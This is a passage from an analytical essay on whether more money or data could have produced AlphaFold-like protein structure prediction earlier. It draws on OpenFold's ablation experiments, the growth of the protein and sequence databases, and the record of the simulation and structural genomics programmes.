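New experimental structures don't explain the improvement either. Jumper says AlphaFold 1 and 2 trained on the same structures. Ahdritz and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2's design on just 1,000 protein chains, less than 1% of the usual number, and it scored 0.64 on lDDT, slightly above AlphaFold 1's 0.62. Jumper concludes that the new ideas were worth a hundred times as much data. That slightly overstates their value, because the smaller training set still came with full alignments from modern sequence databases.

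### Whether AlphaFold 2 was different in kind

AlQuraishi regarded AlphaFold 1 as faster progress of the usual sort and AlphaFold 2 as an entirely different kind of advance. Results in contact prediction support his view. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that the precision of contact prediction was still around 70% in 2020, so the approach that had driven the field's progress from 2011 to 2018 was no longer improving much.

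The precedents Mohammed AlQuraishi lists make AlphaFold 2 look like less of a break from earlier work. He had published an end-to-end model in 2018, and simpler versions of attention over aligned sequences already existed. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he adds that his group had spent two years working on refining structures with networks that handle rotation, and that the cost of computing had slowed the work.

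More money would presumably have helped that project, but the ablations suggest it would have produced one of the less important parts of AlphaFold 2. No single component accounts for much of the gain, so no single grant would have been enough. One reviewer of DeepMind's paper said it contained six or seven papers' worth of ideas, and someone had to get them all working together.

I think AlQuraishi is right about the system as a whole, even though several of its parts were familiar. Combining Xu's and Zhang's methods would probably have produced something like AlphaFold 1, but no similar combination of existing methods would have produced AlphaFold 2.

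### How much earlier money could have brought each system

The last major idea AlphaFold 1 borrowed was the residual network, from 2015. Predicting distances instead of contacts was a simple change once somebody thought of it. A well-organised team with both Xu's and Zhang's skills that started in 2016 could plausibly have reached the same accuracy in 2017, about a year early. A team that began combining convolutional networks with the new contact methods in 2012 might have reached it two or three years early, if it had found enough sequences.

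Money alone would have done less to speed up AlphaFold 2. Attention-based networks appeared in 2017 and BERT in late 2018, and DeepMind's strong, already well-funded team finished in mid-2020. If we count only ideas that other people had published, AlphaFold 2 could have come perhaps a year earlier at most.

A focused team can also produce new ideas. DeepMind's team invented the triangle updates, the free-floating amino acids, the error measure and its own form of invariant attention, mostly by trying things and measuring the results. Jumper says that a very successful machine learning researcher is wrong nine times out of ten, and that the real cost of computing comes from testing the ideas that fail. If he is right, a funder can help a team find ideas by paying for more attempts.

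The attempts need not have been very expensive. Jumper compares the project to hitting 18 doubles in baseball rather than one or two home runs. If each double was a successful idea, and nine ideas failed for each one that worked, the team tried about 180. OpenFold reached most of its accuracy in 1,500 GPU-hours, so 180 tests of that length would take 270,000 GPU-hours, a little over five times as many as the final run. At the earlier estimate of $100,000 for the final run on 2012 hardware, the tests and the final run together would have cost about $640,000. The real number of experiments could easily be several times higher, but a rich funder could have afforded that too.

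David Baker's laboratory, sometimes cited as evidence that focused effort is enough, is better evidence that a good laboratory can catch up quickly than that it could have got there first. Baker told the BBVA Foundation that after Jumper outlined AlphaFold 2's underlying concepts in December 2020, the group began meeting every week to work through different ideas systematically. It released the less accurate RoseTTAFold the following year. When those meetings began, the group already knew that the problem was solvable and roughly how DeepMind had solved it.

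The reply is most convincing for the protein-specific ideas. Using triangles of distances and treating amino acids as free-floating did not depend on discoveries from 2017, and a team as good as DeepMind's might have found these ideas several years earlier. The reply is much less convincing for attention, which a far larger research community developed while working on translation. A protein team could have invented attention, but funders could not have counted on it.

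AlQuraishi thought that without DeepMind, the ideas in AlphaFold 2 might have emerged from several laboratories over ten years instead of four. On that estimate, concentrated effort had already saved a good deal of time by 2020. Starting the same effort in 2012 instead of 2016 would probably have brought AlphaFold 2 forward by less than four years, because the team would have spent much of the extra time working with weaker networks. Two or three years seems a reasonable guess, assuming the team found a substitute for attention or was ready to adopt it as soon as it appeared.

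## Protein databases and what smaller ones could have supported

A team that had AlphaFold 2's full design in 2005 would have had to train it on that year's databases. The PDB then held about a fifth as many structures as in 2020, and the main sequence database held about a hundredth as many sequences.

### How the databases grew

| End of year | PDB entries | Distinct proteins in the PDB | Protein sequences | Metagenomic proteins |
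|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 507 | 232 | 18,000 | – |
| 1995 | 3,812 | 1,451 | 50,000 | – |
| 2000 | 13,583 | 5,254 | 400,000 | – |
| 2005 | 34,014 | 14,051 | 2 million | 1 million |
| 2010 | 69,486 | 29,583 | 12 million | over 6 million |
| 2015 | 114,295 | 47,018 | 55 million | over 2 billion |
| 2020 | 172,815 | 70,490 | 190 million | over 4 billion |

The structure counts come from *PDB Statistics*, published by RCSB PDB, the American centre that helps run the archive. In its count of distinct proteins, sequences that are at least 95% identical count as one. The sequence column gives approximate totals for UniProt, the main public database, and its predecessors. The last column is rougher still, because it gives the sizes of large collections from around each date rather than a total. Metagenomics means sequencing all the DNA in a sample of seawater, soil or gut contents at once, without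 growing the organisms in it.

Known structures multiplied in the 1990s because laboratories could make large amounts of a protein in bacteria, X-ray sources were brighter, and journals began to require authors to deposit their structures. Around 2000, structural genomics programmes such as the US Protein Structure Initiative sped up the growth further. *The role of structural bioinformatics resources* describes the growth as essentially exponential for many years and then roughly linear, partly because researchers had already solved many of the easier proteins. Cryo-electron microscopy, which needs no crystals, became a major source too late to matter much here. By the end of 2016 it had supplied only 1,378 entries, according to RCSB PDB, or about 1% of the archive.

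The number of known sequences grew much faster. Scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium in 1995. Around the same time, the curators of SWISS-PROT, who annotated each protein by hand, added a supplement called TrEMBL. *The SWISS-PROT protein sequence database and its supplement TrEMBL in 2000* (Bairoch and Apweiler, 2000) describes how a computer filled it by translating the protein-coding stretches in a public DNA database. Sequencing machines then improved, and Debora Marks and colleagues estimated in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* (2011) that sequencing capacity had risen by several orders of magnitude in a decade. The 2015 figure understates the growth because UniProt deleted redundant entries that March, causing the sharp drop shown in *Automated assessment of biological database assertions using the scientific literature*.

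The first very large metagenomic collection came from an ocean voyage. *The Sorcerer II Global Ocean Sampling Expedition* (2007) reports 6.12 million predicted proteins, which nearly doubled the number known at the time.

### What the PDB cost

RCSB PDB's *Impact* cites a 2017 estimate that recreating the archive would cost $12 billion, or about $90,000 per entry. It puts the current figure at over $20 billion, assuming $100,000 per structure. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gives a lower estimate, from 2014, of $1–10 billion to redo nearly 90,000 structures, with each costing the most efficient laboratories about $70,000.

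These are replacement costs at recent prices, and laboratories may have spent more or less the first time. By this rough measure, the structures cost thousands of times as much as the computing for AlphaFold 2's final training run. Governments had paid for most of the structures for other reasons.

### Why a co-evolution method needs both

AlphaFold 2 needs an alignment as input for every protein, and it needs experimental structures as the correct answers during training.

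A shortage of structures has different effects from a shortage of sequences. The network can apply what it learns from one protein's structure to a completely different protein, so a limited set of structures may be enough for all proteins. But the pairs of positions that mutate together in one protein family give no information about which positions touch in another, so each new protein needs sequences from its own relatives, however many structures are available.

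Sequences are also useful without any structures to train on. The 2011 contact predictions used only sequence alignments, and Ahdritz and colleagues cite this as a reason to be cautious about their own experiments with small training sets. Alignments already contain much of the structural information, so they help a network a lot even when it has few structures to learn from.

### OpenFold's small training sets

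Ahdritz and colleagues trained new networks with AlphaFold 2's design on parts of their full set of about 132,000 protein chains. They began with random subsets of 17,000, 10,000, 5,000, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,000 chains, and trained on each for at least 7,000 steps. That is less than a tenth of a full training run, but it covers the period when accuracy rises fastest. They left out self-distillation because structures predicted by a fully trained network would have leaked information from the full set. They also ran the tests with and without templates, which are known structures of related proteins, and found little difference.

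With the full set of chains, the network's average lDDT peaked at 0.83, after 20,000 steps. With 10,000 chains, about 8% of the full set, it still exceeded 0.81. With 1,000 chains it fell to 0.64, but that was still slightly above the 0.62 of AlphaFold 1, which had trained on more than 100,000.

A random subset still contains some of every kind of protein, so Ahdritz and colleagues also removed whole kinds. They used CATH, a classification of protein domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. CATH sorts domains into classes by how much of them is helices (coils) and sheets (strands lying side by side), then into 42 architectures by how those pieces are arranged in space, and then into 1,385 topologies by how the chain connects them.

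They removed 100 topologies from the training data for one set of runs and five architectures for another, each time training on all or some of the remaining data. In the last set, one network trained almost entirely on helical proteins and another on sheet proteins. They trained all the networks without templates and scored them on the same nearly 200 recent structures as before.

| Training data | Average lDDT |
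|---|---|
| All remaining topologies | 0.806 |
| 50% of them | 0.786 |
| 10% | 0.678 |
| 5% | 0.567 |
| All remaining architectures | 0.795 |
| 50% of them | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.586 |
| Mostly helical proteins | 0.689 |
| Mostly sheet proteins | 0.713 |

The variety of protein chains in the training set mattered more than their number. A model trained on about 2,000 chains from 5% of topologies did worse than one trained on 1,000 chains chosen at random. Similarly, a model trained on about 6,400 chains from 10% of topologies did worse than one trained on a random 5,000.

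The networks also predicted shapes they had never trained on surprisingly well. On the 100 removed topologies, the network trained on 5% of the others scored nearly 0.6. A network trained on a single architecture also peaked near 0.6 on the removed architectures. The two networks trained on mostly helical and mostly sheet proteins, respectively, scored above 0.7 on domains that mix helices and sheets. This result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the mostly helical proteins contain some sheets and the mostly sheet proteins contain some helices. Those two training sets were also fairly large, with 15,400 and 21,100 chains.

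The two networks made the mistakes you would expect from their training. The helix-trained network predicted the helices of the rice protein Lsi1 accurately, but it failed to form proper sheets in the human protein TMED1 and added a small helix where none belonged. The sheet-trained network did reasonably well on TMED1 but gave Lsi1 badly aligned helices and a false sheet. Neither network got the overall shape completely wrong.

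Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mainly from local patterns rather than from whole folds. Consistent with this, it learns short stretches first. After 1,000 steps of a normal run, it scored above 50 on GDT_TS for stretches of ten amino acids but below 10 for whole proteins. Even a small archive contains many examples of local patterns. If the average chain has 250 amino acids, 1,000 chains contain about 240,000 overlapping stretches of ten and 31 million pairs of positions.

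However, these experiments measured accuracy early in training, and a score of 0.81 is well short of the 0.911 that OpenFold reached after full training. Nobody trained the 10,000-chain network to the end, and it might not have kept improving. It had already trained on each chain about 90 times in 7,000 steps, and a full run would raise that to about 1,200 times, which could lead it to memorise them. Self-distillation might have helped by adding new examples. The results therefore show that a small archive could have supported a much better system than AlphaFold 1, but not whether it could have supported near-experimental accuracy.

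### Why the answer is not 1999

The PDB passed 10,000 entries in 1999 and ended the year with 10,959. Many entries are repeats, such as the same protein with one mutation or with a different drug attached, so the archive may not have been enough to train AlphaFold 2 to most of its accuracy then. The table shows when the archive first passed the sizes of some of OpenFold's subsets, counting proteins in three ways.

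| Number | All entries | Groups at 95% identity | Groups at 70% identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
| 5,000 | 1997 | 2000 | 2001 |
| 10,000 | 1999 | 2004 | 2005 |
| 17,000 | 2002 | 2007 | 2007 |

At the end of 1999, the Protein Data Bank (PDB) held only 4,175 distinct proteins by RCSB PDB's count at 95% sequence identity, and 3,427 at 70%. Those totals are closer to OpenFold's 5,000-chain or 2,500-chain subset than to its 10,000-chain one. OpenFold's full set of 132,000 chains excludes exact duplicates but not near-duplicates, so a random 10,000 of them would include some near-duplicates. The 10,000-chain subset is therefore probably equivalent to slightly fewer than 10,000 distinct proteins, which the PDB had by 2003 or 2004.

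The early archive was also less varied in its folds. According to *An assessment of the amount of untapped fold level novelty*, Steven Brenner and Michael Levitt found in 2000 that among newly solved proteins with no clear sequence similarity to earlier ones, the share with a new fold had fallen from about half in 1990 to less than a quarter. Structural biologists had thus found many, but not all, of the common folds by 2000. OpenFold's accuracy score fell by only 0.02 when it trained on half of the available topologies, so the missing folds probably mattered less than the smaller number of proteins.

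The modern alignments that came with every OpenFold subset are a more serious problem. In 1999, alignments for the same proteins would have contained only a few related sequences each, or none.

DeepMind had also developed the design with the full archive available. A team with 4,000 proteins would have had fewer for testing, so AlphaFold 2's many small improvements, often worth a point or two, would have been harder to distinguish from chance variation. The comparison with AlphaFold 1 is also inexact, because the 0.64 is an average over recent structures from CAMEO, a continuous public test, while the 0.62 is a median over CASP targets, which are probably harder.

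The direct test would be to train AlphaFold 2's design to completion on only the structures and sequences available by an earlier year, such as 2005, and try it on the 2020 CASP proteins. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### How many relatives a protein needs

Jumper and colleagues measured how AlphaFold 2's accuracy depends on the number of sequences in the alignment, after discounting close copies. Accuracy fell substantially when there were fewer than about 30 sequences, and improved only a little beyond about 100. They suggest that the network first uses the alignment to find the protein's rough shape, then refines the details largely without it.

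Earlier methods needed far more. Ovchinnikov, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Protein structure determination using metagenome sequence data*, tested Rosetta, the folding software of David Baker's laboratory, on 27 large families with known structures. They predicted contacts from co-evolution, then repeated the work with fewer and fewer sequences. Their measure of depth was

$$N_f = \frac{\text{number of distinct sequences}}{\sqrt{\text{protein length}}}$$

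where sequences count as distinct if they are less than 80% identical. The method usually found the right fold when $N_f$ was at least 16. At 64, the models were about as good as ones built from the known structure of a related protein.

For a protein of 225 amino acids, whose square root is 15, these thresholds are 240 and 960 distinct sequences. AlphaFold 2 produced better structures from 30 to 100 sequences than the 2017 method did from 960. The counts are roughly comparable because Jumper and colleagues also discounted sequences more than 80% identical. Better design therefore reduced the need for sequences by a factor of ten or more, as it also reduced the need for structures.

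A protein database that was much too small for the methods of its time may have been large enough for AlphaFold 2, which affects estimates of how early such a system could have worked. Fukasawa and Tomii (2019), in *Accurate Classification of Biological and non-Biological Interfaces in Protein Crystal Structures*, aligned the same benchmark proteins against sequence databases from 2011 and 2016. They considered an alignment deep enough if it had at least as many distinct groups of sequences as the protein had amino acids. 78% of the proteins met this threshold with the 2011 database, and 92% did with the 2016 database.

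A protein of 225 amino acids that only just passed in 2011 had about 225 distinct relatives, more than AlphaFold 2 needs. The main sequence database doubled about every two years between 2005 and 2010. If each family grew at the same rate, such a protein would have had 30 relatives in about 2005 and 100 in about 2009. So for roughly three-quarters of these proteins, the sequences AlphaFold 2 needed were probably available at some point between about 2005 and 2009.

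That estimate is somewhat optimistic because the benchmark consists of proteins that researchers had already crystallised, and biologists tend to study large, well-known families. The proteins in CASP's hardest category often have few known relatives.

### What metagenomes added

Ovchinnikov and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, 5,211 families with no known structure and no detectable relative that had one. In 2015, only 8% of these families reached an $N_f$ of 64 with sequences from ordinary databases. Adding metagenomic sequences raised this to 25%, and some families grew a hundredfold. The group then produced models it trusted for 614 families, including 137 with folds absent from the PDB. By the time the paper came out, experimenters had solved structures from five of the families, and all five resembled the models.

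AlphaFold 2 could have used many of the families that were still too small. With metagenomic sequences included, about two-thirds of the 5,211 families had an $N_f$ above 4, which means more than 60 distinct relatives for a protein of 225 amino acids.

Metagenomes helped AlphaFold 2 mostly with a few difficult proteins. It used two databases with metagenomic sequences, MGnify and the Big Fantastic Database, which covers 2.2 billion proteins. Jumper and colleagues reran AlphaFold 2 on the 2020 CASP proteins without these databases. Leaving out one lowered the average GDT_TS by less than a point, and leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points. AlphaFold 2 could therefore probably have reached near-experimental accuracy for most proteins without any metagenomes, although this test changed only the alignments used for prediction,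 not the network's training.

The source of the sequences matters as well as the number. *How much metagenome data is needed for protein structure prediction* compares three projects. The first used two billion metagenomic proteins to predict structures for the 614 families above. The second used only 97 million proteins, all from the ocean, and predicted structures for 27 families that the first had missed. The third used 4.25 billion from guts, lakes, soil and fermentation tanks, and predicted structures for 1,044 families. A funder who chose environments carefully could have helped predict structures for particular families with a fairly small collection.

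Useful sequences show no sign of running out. *Unraveling the functional dark matter through global metagenomics* (2023) reports 106,198 new families of related proteins, each with more than 100 members, from 26,931 metagenomes. This doubled the number of known families of that size.

The newest systems use even more sequences. ESMFold2, from the research organisation Biohub, uses a language model trained on billions of proteins, many of them metagenomic. Lab Manager's *How a New Protein-Folding AI Generates Over One Billion Structures for Research* (2026) reports that Biohub has used ESMFold2 to build an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. Another recent system, SeedFold, was trained partly on predicted structures for 23 million metagenomic sequences, according to seongokryu's *protein ai part8 data landscape* (2026). Meanwhile the PDB grew by only 42% between 2020 and 2025. Developers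 who want more data now get it mostly from sequencing and from older models' predictions. These systems show what extra data can add, but only experiments like OpenFold's can measure the minimum needed.

### Which came later, and whether money could have hurried it

By 2004 or 2005, the PDB had enough distinct proteins to train AlphaFold 2's design to an lDDT of around 0.8, given good alignments. Near-experimental accuracy may have required more proteins. By 2010 the PDB held about 30,000 distinct proteins, half as many as in April 2018, the cutoff for DeepMind's training data, and OpenFold's results suggest that halving the data would have reduced accuracy only slightly. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the PDB had enough structures sometime between 2005 and 2010.

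Enough protein sequences probably became available slightly later than enough structures. Databases held enough related sequences for well-studied proteins by about 2009, but for many harder proteins only in the following years. Both kinds of data were probably sufficient for AlphaFold 2 by about 2010, give or take perhaps three years. The attention-based networks it used did not exist until 2017, so a lack of data did not delay it.

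AlphaFold 1 is different because its methods were closer to the ones that needed hundreds of related sequences. The 2017 review *Co-evolution techniques are reshaping the way we do structural bioinformatics* describes too few sequences as the main limitation of co-evolution methods, and estimates that about a quarter of protein families had enough. A team that tried to build AlphaFold 1 in 2012 would have had too few sequences for many of the hard CASP targets. By 2015, metagenomic databases would have solved a good part of this problem.

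More money could have produced the structures sooner, but it would have taken a lot. Having 10,000 distinct proteins in 1999 instead of 2004 would have meant solving about 5,800 more by then. At $70,000–100,000 each, that is $400–600 million, and the actual cost would have been higher because laboratories in the 1990s were less efficient than those figures imply. Choosing targets for their novelty would have yielded more new kinds of structure for the same money. In the structural genomics programme that did so, 16% of the solved domains had a new fold or belonged to a new superfamily (a group of distantly related proteins), compared with 4% elsewhere.

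Buying sequences early would have been a worse use of money, because their price was falling quickly. If it fell about as fast as capacity rose, a funder in 2001 would have paid hundreds or thousands of times as much per sequence as one in 2011. The ocean expedition nearly doubled the number of known proteins, but the ordinary growth of the databases did the same every two years.

Using sequences that already existed would have been far cheaper than solving new structures. Metagenomic collections had been growing since the mid-2000s for ecology and microbiology, and Ovchinnikov and colleagues describe their sequences as coming from "a completely different research area". Ovchinnikov's group did not publish its large-scale use of them for structure prediction until 2017. A funder in 2012 could have paid a few people to search those collections for relatives of the hard proteins.

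## Large investments in protein folding that did not solve structure prediction

Five large programmes on protein folding or protein structures began between 1999 and 2008. The two with published budgets had a combined budget of as much as $1.15 billion. None of the five produced a method that predicted structures with near-experimental accuracy.

| Programme | Start | Money | Main aim | Method |
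|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene (IBM) | 1999 | $100 million | how proteins fold; new computer designs | physical simulation |
| Folding@home (Stanford) | 2000 | grants and volunteers' computers, no published total | how proteins fold and misfold | many short simulations |
| Protein Structure Initiative (US government) | 2000 | $765 million to 2010, then up to $290 million | structures for every protein family | laboratory experiments |
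| Rosetta@home (University of Washington) | 2005 | grants and volunteers' computers, no published total | structure prediction | searching for low-energy shapes |
| Anton (D. E. Shaw Research) | 2008 | private, unpublished | how proteins move and fold | very long simulations |

Only Rosetta@home was intended mainly to predict structures. Three of the others studied the folding process, which is a separate problem. Even after AlphaFold 2, AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that solving it might take another 5, 10 or 100 years.

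### How physical simulation works

A simulation starts with a position and a velocity for every atom. It also needs a force field, a formula for the energy of any arrangement of the atoms. In simplified form:

$$V = \sum_{\text{bonds}} k\,(b - b_0)^2 + \sum_{i<j}\left[\frac{q_i q_j}{4\pi\varepsilon_0 r_{ij}} + 4\epsilon_{ij}\left(\frac{\sigma_{ij}^{12}}{r_{ij}^{12}} - \frac{\sigma_{ij}^{6}}{r_{ij}^{6}}\right)\right]$$

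The first sum treats each chemical bond as a spring with a preferred length $b_0$. Real force fields have similar terms for bond angles and for twists around bonds. The second sum covers pairs of atoms at distance $r_{ij}$. Its first term describes the electric force between their charges, and the rest describes a force that repels atoms when they nearly overlap and weakly attracts them when they are slightly further apart.

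The slope of this energy gives the force $F$ on each atom, and the program then moves every atom a tiny step forward in time:

$$x(t + \Delta t) = 2x(t) - x(t - \Delta t) + \frac{F(t)}{m}\,\Delta t^2$$

Now that all the atoms have moved, all the forces have changed, so the program calculates them again and takes another step.

The steps have to be extremely short because the fastest bonds, those to hydrogen atoms, vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is $10^{-15}$ seconds). If a step is too long, atoms overshoot and the simulation breaks down. Most programs use steps of 1 femtosecond, or about 2 if they hold the lengths of bonds to hydrogen fixed.

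The villin headpiece, a fragment of 35 amino acids, is one of the fastest-folding proteins known and takes about 5 microseconds. Simulating that once takes

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{-6}}{2 \times 10^{-15}} = 2.5 \times 10^9 \text{ steps}$$

Many ordinary proteins take milliseconds or seconds. A protein that folds in one second would need $5 \times 10^{14}$ steps.

Each step also takes a lot of computation, mostly because of the water around the protein. Fitch, Germain and colleagues (2003), in *Blue Matter, An Application Framework for Molecular Simulation on Blue Gene*, give a figure of about 30,000 atoms for a folded protein of 200 amino acids in water, and only around a tenth of those atoms belong to the protein. Replacing the water molecules with a smooth background takes much less computation, but it changes the results in some important cases. Ignoring the electric forces between distant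 atoms also reduces the computation, but it can produce behaviour that no real protein shows.

Techglimpse's *IBM’s Blue Gene exploring Protein Folding mystery* reproduces a rough estimate of the computation needed to simulate one protein for 100 microseconds. With 32,000 atoms, there are about $10^9$ interactions to calculate at each step, and the simulation takes $10^{11}$ steps of 1 femtosecond. A computer doing $10^{15}$ operations a second would need three years. The total is about $10^{23}$ operations, some 30 times the estimate for training AlphaFold 2.

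### Blue Gene

IBM announced Blue Gene in December 1999 as a five-year project with a budget of $100 million. Salon's *Blue Gene* (1999) reported that the machine would be 1,000 times as powerful as Deep Blue and that its first task would be protein folding. Fitch, Germain and colleagues write that the project aimed to understand mechanisms such as folding through large simulations and to explore new designs for very parallel computers. Predicting structures was not a goal, and some of the money would have gone into computer design whatever the biologists found.

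By 2003 IBM was not relying on protein folding alone. *IBM gears up to gene challenge* (Crease, 2003) described the company recruiting users from climate research, finance, weapons research and earthquake prediction. The first machine, Blue Gene/L, came out in November 2004, according to the *Overview of the IBM Blue Gene/P Project*. Its full version had a planned peak of 360 teraFLOP/s, about a third of the petaFLOP/s IBM had originally aimed for. Blue Gene/L was still the world's fastest computer for more than three years.

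Blue Gene/L was much too slow for watching proteins fold. Fitch, Rayshubskiy and colleagues ran a system of 43,222 atoms on up to 16,384 of its nodes, a quarter of the full machine. Each step took just over 3 milliseconds, so the machine could simulate 50 nanoseconds a day. At that speed, 100 microseconds would take five and a half years. Adding nodes helps only up to a point, because nodes can share the work within a step, but each step must wait for the previous one to finish. IBM's researchers did get useful results from shorter simulations, including an explanation of how a single mutation disrupts the structure of the enzyme lysozyme.

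At a quarter of its peak speed, the full Blue Gene/L machine would have needed roughly 13 months for AlphaFold 2's training run, ignoring the limits of its memory. So around 2005 IBM had built a machine with almost enough computing power to train a system like AlphaFold 2, but nobody knew how to design one.

### Folding@home and Anton

Vijay Pande's group at Stanford launched Folding@home in October 2000 to get around the problem of consecutive steps. Volunteers' computers each ran a short simulation of the same protein. Small proteins often wait a long time in an unfolded state and then fold quickly, at an unpredictable moment. If the average wait is $\tau$, the chance of seeing a protein fold during a much shorter simulation of length $t$ is

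$$1 - e^{-t/\tau} \approx \frac{t}{\tau}$$

If a protein waits an average of 10 microseconds before folding and each simulation covers 10 nanoseconds, about one run in a thousand will fold, so 10,000 volunteers running one simulation each should see about ten folding events. The method fails if folding, once it starts, takes longer than the simulation, or if the protein has to pass through several slow stages. Pande's group later dealt with some of those cases by using statistics to join short runs together.

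In 2002 the group used this approach on a designed protein of 23 amino acids. The simulations gave a folding time of about 6 microseconds, close to the roughly 7.5 microseconds measured in the laboratory. This was a success in predicting how fast a tiny protein folds, not in predicting protein structures.

In September 2007 Folding@home passed one petaFLOP/s, before any single supercomputer did. At that rate, it took roughly 35 days to perform as many operations as AlphaFold 2's training run used. Folding@home couldn't have trained an AlphaFold, because volunteers' home connections were far too slow for their computers to train one large network together. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that protein research as a whole was short of computing power.

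David Shaw had made a fortune from a hedge fund, and his company D. E. Shaw Research built Anton, a supercomputer that could do almost nothing except molecular simulation. Its chips had circuits designed specifically to calculate the forces between atoms. From 2008, it could simulate about 17 microseconds of molecular motion a day for a system of around 24,000 atoms.

| Folding time | Steps of 2 femtoseconds | Blue Gene/L, at 50 nanoseconds a day | Anton, at 17 microseconds a day |
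|---|---|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | $2.5 \times 10^9$ | 100 days | 7 hours |
| 100 microseconds | $5 \times 10^{10}$ | 5.5 years | 6 days |
| 1 millisecond | $5 \times 10^{11}$ | 55 years | 2 months |
| 1 second | $5 \times 10^{14}$ | 55,000 years | 160 years |

(The Blue Gene/L system had nearly twice as many atoms, so the table overstates Anton's advantage somewhat.)

In 2011 Shaw's team published simulations of 12 small proteins, each 10 to 80 amino acids long. The simulations lasted from 100 microseconds to a millisecond, and the proteins repeatedly unfolded and refolded into the shapes that experimenters had found. The team used the same force field for all 12. For these proteins, physics alone predicted the structure, without related sequences or training on known structures. This is the strongest evidence that funding simulation was reasonable.

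Larger and slower proteins remained out of reach. The 12 simulated proteins were among the fastest-folding known, and a typical protein has several hundred amino acids. In 2012 the same company tried to improve rough models of 24 proteins, taken from a CASP category for refining predictions, by simulating each for at least 100 microseconds. Most of the models drifted away from the correct structure. Shaw's team concluded that the main limit was errors in the force field, which a faster computer would not correct.

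### Rosetta and its volunteers

Rosetta, from David Baker's laboratory, takes each stretch of three or nine amino acids and collects the shapes that similar stretches have in the PDB. It then swaps these fragments in and out at random, mostly keeping changes that improve an energy score, and repeats this from thousands of starting points. It doesn't need to follow the real path of folding, so it avoids simulating that path in femtosecond steps.

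In 2005 Baker's group reported predictions within 1.5 ångströms for some proteins shorter than 85 amino acids. The group thought the main remaining problem was searching through enough shapes. More computers should help with that kind of problem, and Baker's laboratory launched its volunteer computing network, Rosetta@home, the same year.

A year later the laboratory borrowed Blue Gene as well. *SDSC Helps Speed High-Tech Drug Design* (Mueller, 2006) describes a CASP prediction run on more than 40,000 Blue Gene processors. It took less than three hours, while the same job had previously taken weeks.

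This demonstration is probably the closest anyone came to testing whether structure prediction in 2006 just needed more computing. One demonstration can't settle the question, but Rosetta@home kept supplying computing power for years, and the best scores on CASP's hardest targets barely changed until 2012.

More computing probably didn't solve structure prediction because the number of possible shapes grows exponentially with a protein's length. Suppose each amino acid has three possible local shapes, and a program tries combinations blindly. A chain of $n$ amino acids then has $3^n$ combinations, so 10,000 times as much computing lets the program handle only about eight more amino acids ($\log_3 10{,}000 \approx 8.4$). Rosetta's search was far better than blind, but it still got much harder as proteins got longer. Co-evolution later helped by ruling out most of the combinations in advance,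 which took an idea and more sequences rather than more computing.

### The Protein Structure Initiative

The largest budget went to laboratory experiments. *Protein Structure Initiative Meeting*, from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes a workshop held there in April 1998. The workshop followed up a proposal to sort all proteins into families by sequence and solve the structure of one representative from each family. Computers would then predict the structures of the other members from the solved one, a technique called homology modelling.

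The Protein Structure Initiative began in 2000. According to NIGMS (2007), its mission was to make the structures of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences. AlphaFold 2 eventually did something very close to this, so the initiative was in a sense a structure prediction programme, though it spent nearly all its money on determining structures experimentally.

Published figures for the cost of the Protein Structure Initiative differ. Norvell's *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later* gives $270 million for the first phase, which ended in 2005, while NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel* gives $340.6 million. The panel's figure includes an unusually expensive year in which NIGMS paid for new X-ray facilities, while Norvell's is close to what the research centres alone would have cost. The panel projected another $424.8 million for the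 second phase, bringing its total for both phases to $765.4 million. For the third phase, Technology Networks' *NIH Grants Will Advance Studies of the Form and Function of Proteins* reports grants of up to $290 million over five years.

The number of structures is also uncertain. RCSB PDB's *Structural Biology Highlights* counts nearly 7,000 by 2015, and *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) counts more than 9,400. If NIH spent all the money, each structure cost between $110,000 and $150,000 on average. The cost fell as the centres gained practice, from $138,000 per structure in the fifth year to $94,000 in the sixth, according to NIGMS.

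In 2007 the panel of outside scientists praised this production line but condemned the plan behind it. Of the protein chains the centres solved, 71% were novel, compared with 16% elsewhere. But sequencing was revealing new protein families faster than anyone could solve their structures. The panel cited a count of about 300,000 clusters of related sequences. Only around 10,000 of these had a known structure, and the programme had supplied about 15% of those, so seven years of work had covered less than 1% of all the clusters.

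The panel also found that the programme had spent "only a small fraction" as much on modelling methods as on experiments, and thought this might have reduced the value of the structures. NIGMS did not fund its two modelling centres until 2006. Jeremy Berg, the director of NIGMS, replied that most of the new families had only one or a few known members, so solving structures from the large families could still cover many proteins. But before the third phase, NIH accepted that covering all known sequences might not be possible in the short term.

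### What the experiments contributed to AlphaFold

AlQuraishi thinks the structural genomics programmes, as people call these efforts to solve structures in bulk, "set the stage, in part" for DeepMind. Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of structural genomics*, make a stronger claim. They discuss Protein 3000, a Japanese programme that produced 3,199 entries for the PDB and was the most expensive life science project Japan's government had ever funded. Many of the structures were of proteins with no known function, and critics at the time attacked the way the project's money had been distributed. Standley and colleagues reply that deep learning depended directly on the broad coverage these programmes had aimed for, so the critics judged too soon. (Standley worked at the Japanese branch of the PDB during the project.)

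The structures did turn out to be more useful than they first seemed, but their effect on AlphaFold's date looks fairly small. Michalska and Joachimiak report that the American programme had produced more than 4,800 structures by the end of its second phase in 2010, 85% of them unique. That is about 4,100 of the roughly 29,600 distinct proteins in the PDB that year. Without them, the archive at the end of 2010 would have been about as large as it was in the second half of 2009. Leaving out programmes in other countries as well would lengthen this delay, but some of the money would have paid for other structures instead.

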